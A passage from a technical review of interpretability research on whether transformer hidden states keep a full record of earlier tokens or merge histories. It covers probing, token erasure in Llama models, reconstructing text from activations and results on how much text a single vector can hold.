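Li and colleagues also overwrote the hidden states at the beginning of the sequence. The stretch they could overwrite without affecting the final answer grew exponentially with depth, because later positions already contained the information needed for it. This shows that the models used the combined shuffles, but not that individual shuffles had disappeared from the hidden states.

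The probes also suggest a compact layout. In some models, a linear probe could identify the current order of three objects but not whether the number of swaps was odd or even. That can happen if the six orders form a hexagon with odd and even ones alternating. A linear probe can identify each corner, but no straight line separates the odd corners from the even ones. If the six orders were linearly independent vectors instead, a linear probe could split them into any two groups, including odd and even.

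In models that first computed whether the permutation was odd or even, the late hidden states for three objects formed a triangular prism, with one corner for each of the six orders. The plot shows only the directions chosen to display those orders, so it doesn't establish that the $6^{100}$ possible sequences of 100 shuffles merge into six hidden states.

### A faint record beside a good summary

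A hidden state can fit a summary closely and still contain a complete record of the input. For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or $-1$, depending on which of two coins is in use. The second stores ten tosses as a binary fraction, scaled to lie between 0 and 0.1. If both coins are equally common and the fractions are roughly evenly distributed, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of about 0.0008. Knowing the coin would then explain 99.9% of the hidden state's variance, even though the second number records every toss.

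A transformer adds no random noise to its hidden states, and 32-bit numbers can easily distinguish the 1,024 values in this example. The remaining 0.4% of variance in the dice model could therefore contain a lot of information about earlier rolls, or only small errors in the model's estimate of the die.

Researchers could test whether hidden states merge different histories by taking hidden states from sequences with the same die and the same last roll, subtracting their average, and training probes on the remainder to predict the roll one place back, then two, and so on. If accuracy fell to chance after a few places, that would be evidence that the hidden states had lost the earlier rolls, although a better probe might still recover them. If accuracy stayed high at fifty places, the hidden states would contain a readable record of past rolls despite fitting the summary almost perfectly.

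A hidden state that keeps a full record of the history may also contain a summary of it. The bracket model could represent the open-bracket count in a separate direction that later layers can use, while also keeping the information that identifies each prefix.

### Comparing histories with the same future

A direct test of merging would group histories by their predictive state and compare distances between hidden states:

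$$M = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2 \text{ for pairs with the same predictive state}}{\text{average of } \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2 \text{ for pairs with different predictive states}}$$

The two histories in each pair, $x$ and $x'$, should differ but have the same length and last token, so that neither length nor the current token affects the result. A value near 0 would mean the model merges histories with the same future, while a value near 1 would mean that having the same future brings hidden states no closer together.

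In the dice model, shuffling all the rolls except the last changes the history but leaves every forecast the same. An easy test would compare how far the hidden state moves after such a shuffle with how far it moves after replacing some rolls with other faces. The sequences should be short enough that there is still uncertainty about the die. Otherwise, replacing a few rolls would hardly change the belief either.

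Plotting the distance between hidden states against the difference between the ideal beliefs would also help. The distance that remains when the beliefs are equal measures how strongly the hidden state reflects information that can't improve any prediction. The plot also avoids having to choose how far apart two predictive states must be to count as different.

Histories with the same next-token odds but different later futures need their own category, because a model can drop that difference in its final layer. The comparisons would distinguish three possibilities:

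| Pair of histories | Full record | Predictive state only | Next-token odds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same predictive state | Apart | Together | Together |
| Same next-token odds, different later futures | Apart | Apart | Together |
| Different next-token odds | Apart | Apart | Apart |

The experimenter should run the comparison on each layer separately and on all layers joined together. Testing only the final layer could understate how much of the history the model keeps.

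Yan and colleagues come close to this test for dice and Markov sequences with their residual variance ratios, which use the task and current token in place of the predictive state. Shai and colleagues provide evidence on the second row of the table, at least within their fitted projection.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X made a related comparison using predictions. He trained two-layer transformers on data whose hidden cause had four states, and sorted the transformers' hidden states into four clusters. He then replaced a hidden state with one from another input, in either the same cluster or a different one, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions.

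| How clearly tokens reveal the cause | Same cluster | Different cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Moderately | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Barely | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Swaps within a cluster changed the predictions much less, but this isn't yet evidence of merging. X formed the clusters from the hidden states themselves, so members of a cluster were already close together. He also made the swap after the last layer, where it always produces the other input's ordinary prediction. The table therefore shows only that inputs with nearby final-layer states tend to have similar predictions. Testing for merging requires checking the converse, whether inputs with the same future have nearby hidden states.

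X had already calculated the ideal beliefs for his data, so it would be easy to group the inputs by belief and measure distances in both layers. Exact matches would be rare with a process like his, so the plot of distance against belief would be more useful than the ratio $M$.

His results also show why the test needs an untrained model for comparison. He used the clusters to estimate the probability that the cause moves from one state to another. When the tokens revealed the cause clearly, the error was 0.114 for trained models and 0.120 for untrained ones. The gap was larger in the moderate condition, where the error was 0.221 for trained models and 0.271 for untrained ones.

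For the dice, an untrained model might merge different orders very well, because its nearly even attention loses much of the order. A low value of $M$ would then be little evidence of what the model had learned. The same effect would also tend to merge bracket prefixes that share the same counts of opening and closing brackets. If a trained bracket model separated those prefixes much more than an untrained one, training would have counteracted the architecture's tendency to merge them.

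## What do read-outs of past tokens find in large language models?

The bracket probe has a separate label for every possible history, which is practical when there are only 35. Meta's Llama-2-7b has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are over 30 trillion possible three-token histories, and longer passages hardly ever repeat. Researchers who study large models therefore train probes to read one earlier token at a time, or train a second model to reconstruct the text.

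A probe for the previous token has to work on passages outside its training data, so its success is better evidence of consistent directions than anything in the bracket experiment. But natural language also makes the previous token easier to guess. If the current token is "York", the previous one was probably "New", and a probe can learn this even if the hidden state holds no record of the previous token. A probe given only the current token would be a fair baseline.

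### Token erasure

Language models split less common words into pieces that often mean nothing by themselves. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hidden state at a word's last piece stores the earlier pieces. They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens of varied text. Each probe took the hidden state at position $t$ and predicted the token at $t+i$, for $i$ from $-3$ (three tokens back) to $1$ (the next token).

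Feucht and colleagues tested the Llama-2-7b probes on 5,063 factual statements that the model completed correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". At the last token of a multi-token subject, the probes' accuracy in identifying both the current token and the preceding ones fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop, and across ordinary text, accuracy declined gradually from layer to layer. The same early drop appeared at the last tokens of multi-token words and names in 500 Wikipedia articles, and also in Llama-3-8b. Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure.

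When the subject was a single token, the probes identified the token before it nearly 100% of the time. A one-token subject has no earlier pieces to combine, so the drop in accuracy seems to come from combining pieces rather than from names themselves.

Feucht and colleagues considered whether the drop occurred because the probes had seen too few names in training. They argue against this because the drop was much weaker for the first and middle tokens of the same names. Test sequences from names were also no rarer in the probes' training data than other test sequences, and the median sequence of either kind didn't appear there at all.

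They then used erasure to find the units that a model treats as words. For each token, they measured how much probability the probes lost between layers 1 and 9:

$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}\!\left(x_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(1)}\right) - P^{(9)}\!\left(x_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(9)}\right)$$

Here $P^{(\ell)}$ is the probability that the layer-$\ell$ probe gives to the correct token. A stretch of text scored highly if the probes could no longer recover the tokens inside it but could still recover those outside it. On Wikipedia, about 45% of the stretches found in Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but they covered less than 2% of all such words and names in the articles, partly because a stretch had to occur at least twice. In Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the stretches were words or names, though others were longer expressions such as "gold medalists". Erasure therefore identifies individual words poorly,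 even though the pattern is clear on average.

### Losing the pieces but keeping the word

A language model's tokeniser normally splits a given word the same way every time. A hidden state that identifies the word "northeastern" therefore also identifies its four tokens, so replacing the tokens with the word loses no information.

A linear probe could still fail on such a state. Llama-2-7b splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and the word's meaning doesn't indicate that its first token is "pat". If the model gives each word a vector unrelated to its pieces, a probe needs examples of "patrolling" to learn that its vector goes with "pat". Most of the test sequences never occurred in the probes' training data, so the probes could not have learned these pairings. Likewise, if each bracket prefix had an unrelated vector, read-outs trained on some prefixes would fail on the rest.

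Erasure is thus good evidence that a model stops storing the previous token in a consistent direction, but weak evidence that the information is gone. A better test would train the probes on other sentences containing the same words. If the probes could then predict the tokens that make up a word, the hidden state would still have to identify that word.

Evidence that a model merges histories has to come from different tokens that spell the same word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) created such cases by splitting words that Llama-2-7b normally treats as one token, for example "table" into "ta" and "ble". They compared the hidden state after the last piece with the state for the intact word, two layers from the end. Among splits that the model handled well, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged about 0.95. A badly handled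 split of a different word scored about 0.43.

The model also made similar predictions after similar states. For the fifth of words with the most similar states, the most likely next token was the same after the split word as after the intact one 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth with the least similar states.

This is closer to real merging than erasure is, but the merging is incomplete. A cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves about 10% of the vector's squared length in other directions, which is more than enough to hold a record of how the word was split. Busigin and Pinter also used this similarity to choose their well-handled splits, so 0.95 isn't typical of all splits. A probe trained to distinguish split words from intact ones would show whether the record survives.

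Copying parts of the computation from a well-handled split of a word into a badly handled one showed where the model merges the pieces. When the two splits shared their last piece, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap in similarity. When they shared their first piece, copying that layer's feed-forward output also closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the current one. The same division of labor appeared in twelve models from eight families. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the last piece of a word attends strongly to the earlier piece in the second and third layers. This attention then falls by up to 90%.

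### A token that becomes readable again

Newer models show a similar loss of readability, although the tests differ. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the current token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. They pooled all tokens, so the results don't show whether accuracy differs at the ends of words.

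The recovery is informative because of the causal mask. Hidden states at earlier positions don't depend on token $t$, and position $t$ can't attend to later ones, so anything specific to token $t$ in a late layer at position $t$ must have passed through that position's middle-layer vectors. Unless the later layers had merely become better at predicting the token from the preceding text, the middle layers held the information in a form that a linear probe read poorly. This argument works only for the current token. A model can retrieve earlier tokens again through attention, so their reappearance wouldn't prove that the vector had kept them.

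The fall near the end is probably related to the model's shift toward predicting the next token. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained 12-layer transformers on web text and probed them for the previous token. The probe's average loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the probability it typically gave to the correct token fell from about 12% to 2%. Over the same layers, the next token became easier to read.

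Kim also built models with two stacks of layers, one to store context and one to predict the next token. In one such model, the loss for the previous token was still only 2.03 in the last layer of the storage stack, but it rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12 of the prediction stack. These models also used the stored record. Disabling the three attention heads that most strongly recorded previous tokens raised the loss on tokens the models could copy from earlier text by 0.10 to 0.20 nats, while disabling comparable heads raised it by at most 0.02.

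Information used for prediction therefore seems to displace the record of recent tokens in the final layers of an ordinary transformer. This makes the bracket result more striking, because Yan and colleagues' probe worked in the final layer.

### How far back one vector reaches

Probes for the last three tokens can't show how long a trace lasts. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this by giving models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text. For prompts $x$ and $x'$ and a shared continuation $c$, the trace after $t$ tokens is

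$$\Delta_\ell(t) = h_\ell(x' \circ c,\, t) - h_\ell(x \circ c,\, t)$$

where $\circ$ joins the prompt to the continuation. Since the continuation is the same, any difference between the two hidden states must come from the prompts.

The part of this difference that was common to all continuations shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. Between tokens 16 and 1,024, this common part shrinks to about 8% of its size with $\alpha = 0.6$ and to about 23% with $\alpha = 0.35$.

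Much of the fading occurs because attention averages over tokens. If attention were spread evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens would receive a share $P/(P+t)$ of it after $t$ more tokens, and this share falls as the text grows. Xiang proves that under certain conditions the trace eventually fades almost as fast as $1/t$, although the theorem is not informative at the lengths he measured. He also finds that the trace lasts longer in untrained models, so a lasting trace is not evidence of learned memory.

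To judge whether a prompt is still readable, Xiang compares its trace with the variation caused by different continuations, averaged over all the numbers in the hidden state. This variation stayed almost constant in trained models, so the prompt became harder to distinguish. But a decoder can rely on directions in which the continuations vary little, so it might read a prompt that seems lost when judged by the average.

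*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to turn the hidden state at the last token of a passage into input for a second language model, which then wrote out a reconstruction of the passage. The score measured how many single words the reconstruction shared with the original, ignoring order, with 1 for a perfect match. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score was about 0.60 for passages of 8 tokens, 0.48 for 16 and 0.36 for 64. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at both 128 and 256.

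The general topic survived better than the wording. In one case, a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list of 14 films for the 80th. Performance collapsed when Zhao and colleagues trained the decoder on vectors paired with unrelated passages, so the decoder's knowledge of language doesn't explain the results. However, each passage gets a single score for all its words. Measuring accuracy at each distance from the last token would show whether the decoder mostly recovers recent words, and testing a decoder that saw only the last few tokens would show how much of the earlier text it can guess.

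Models can reconstruct much less of a text from the hidden state at one token than from the hidden states at all positions. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained models to reconstruct text from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, then asked factual questions about the reconstructions, such as which currency a country uses. Averaged over six kinds of question, accuracy was 64% with the states at all positions, the same as with the original text. With the state at one token, it was 26% or 31%, depending on the reconstruction model. A transformer can attend to earlier positions, so it has little need to collect the whole text in one vector.

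### Recovering tokens by search

Someone who has the model itself can use it to check guesses. Słowikowski and Majewski, whose search recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's last layer, work through a prompt one position at a time, as SipIt does. At each position they adjust a stand-in vector, then try the real tokens closest to it. The aim is to find

$$\hat{x}_t = \arg\min_{v}\; \lVert f(\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{t-1}, v) - h_t \rVert^2$$

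where $f$ runs the model on the tokens recovered so far followed by the guess $v$.

The search needs the model's weights and the last-layer hidden state at every position. The most accurate version took about 28 seconds per token. With a much smaller budget, the search recovered only 35% of prompts from general web pages and 10% from Wikipedia. One wrong token also spoils every later guess, since each depends on it. The search can detect such a mistake because the accumulated mismatch ends up around ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery.

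The search fails mostly on common function words and does better on names and numbers. Linear probes on Llama show the opposite pattern, with pieces of names among the first tokens they fail to recover. The two results come from different models and different tasks. A probe has only the vector and must apply the same simple rule in every context. The search can supply the context and run the model again, so the correct token only has to match better than the alternatives.

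Websites use the same asymmetry to protect passwords. They store a scrambled version of each password that no simple rule can turn back into the original. But anyone who knows the scrambling method can scramble a guess and compare it with the stored version, so a search can recover the password if there are few enough possibilities.

Token erasure and successful search are therefore compatible. A token counts as erased when a linear probe can no longer recover it, but search can still succeed as long as different tokens lead to different hidden states, which the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues almost guarantees. Neither result shows whether one hidden state keeps a long history, because this search, like SipIt, uses each state only to identify the current token.

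Search can also fail when the information is present. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that a simple gradient search got stuck in the deeper layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Limiting the search to combinations of a smaller set of base vectors helped. The improved search used the states at all positions in the middle layer to reconstruct a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token-overlap score of 87 out of 100. A decoder trained without access to the weights scored about 82 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens, so much of the text was readable without running the original model, though not necessarily by a linear probe.

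### How much one vector can hold

In principle, a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has enough room to keep thousands of past tokens. It is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which has enough possible values to distinguish all sequences of up to about 3,900 tokens.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of this capacity a model can use. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted one input vector until the model produced a chosen text after it. They repeated this for each text, and counted a length as successful if the model predicted over 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding ones. They also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed:

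| Text given to Llama-3.1-8B | Longest successful length | Average information from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| Fan fiction newer than the model | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The model can predict much of an ordinary text by itself, so the vector has to supply less information per token than it does for random words. The number of bits was nearly the same in all three cases, which suggests that the limit depends on the amount of information rather than the length of the text.

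This capacity is about 1.2 bits for each number in the vector. The much smaller Pythia-160M reached about half a bit per number on books. At that lower rate, the 128 numbers in the bracket model's hidden state would hold about 66 bits, well above the 14 needed to identify any balanced string of length 20. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ so much, but the bracket model is unlikely to have to summarise for lack of space.

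*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) found that vectors that passed the 99% threshold often failed when the model had to continue from its own output, because one early mistake caused errors in everything after it. For texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96% of tokens correctly when given the right preceding tokens, but only 40% when continuing from its own output. The paper's method instead adds tokens one at a time, moving on only once the model reproduces the text so far without error. This gave exact recovery of 1,438 tokens on average.

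A model can produce a text from a vector without having a useful memory of that text. When Tarasov and colleagues placed one of these vectors before an ordinary prompt, the model did worse on multiple-choice questions, even though the original text was still there. They conclude that the vector steers the model towards the right output and doesn't store the text in a form the model can use flexibly. They also found that equally good vectors for the same text can be nearly perpendicular to each other. A linear probe would probably find no consistent direction for any token in such vectors, even though the model can produce every token from them.

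Each of these vectors was optimised separately for one text, whereas an ordinary hidden state comes from a single pass through the model. The vectors therefore show what a vector of that size can make the model produce, not what the model normally stores. Still, they make it unlikely that vector size explains why Zhao and colleagues recovered only about half the words of a 16-token passage. Either the model doesn't encode the rest clearly enough in that hidden state, or their decoder can't extract it.
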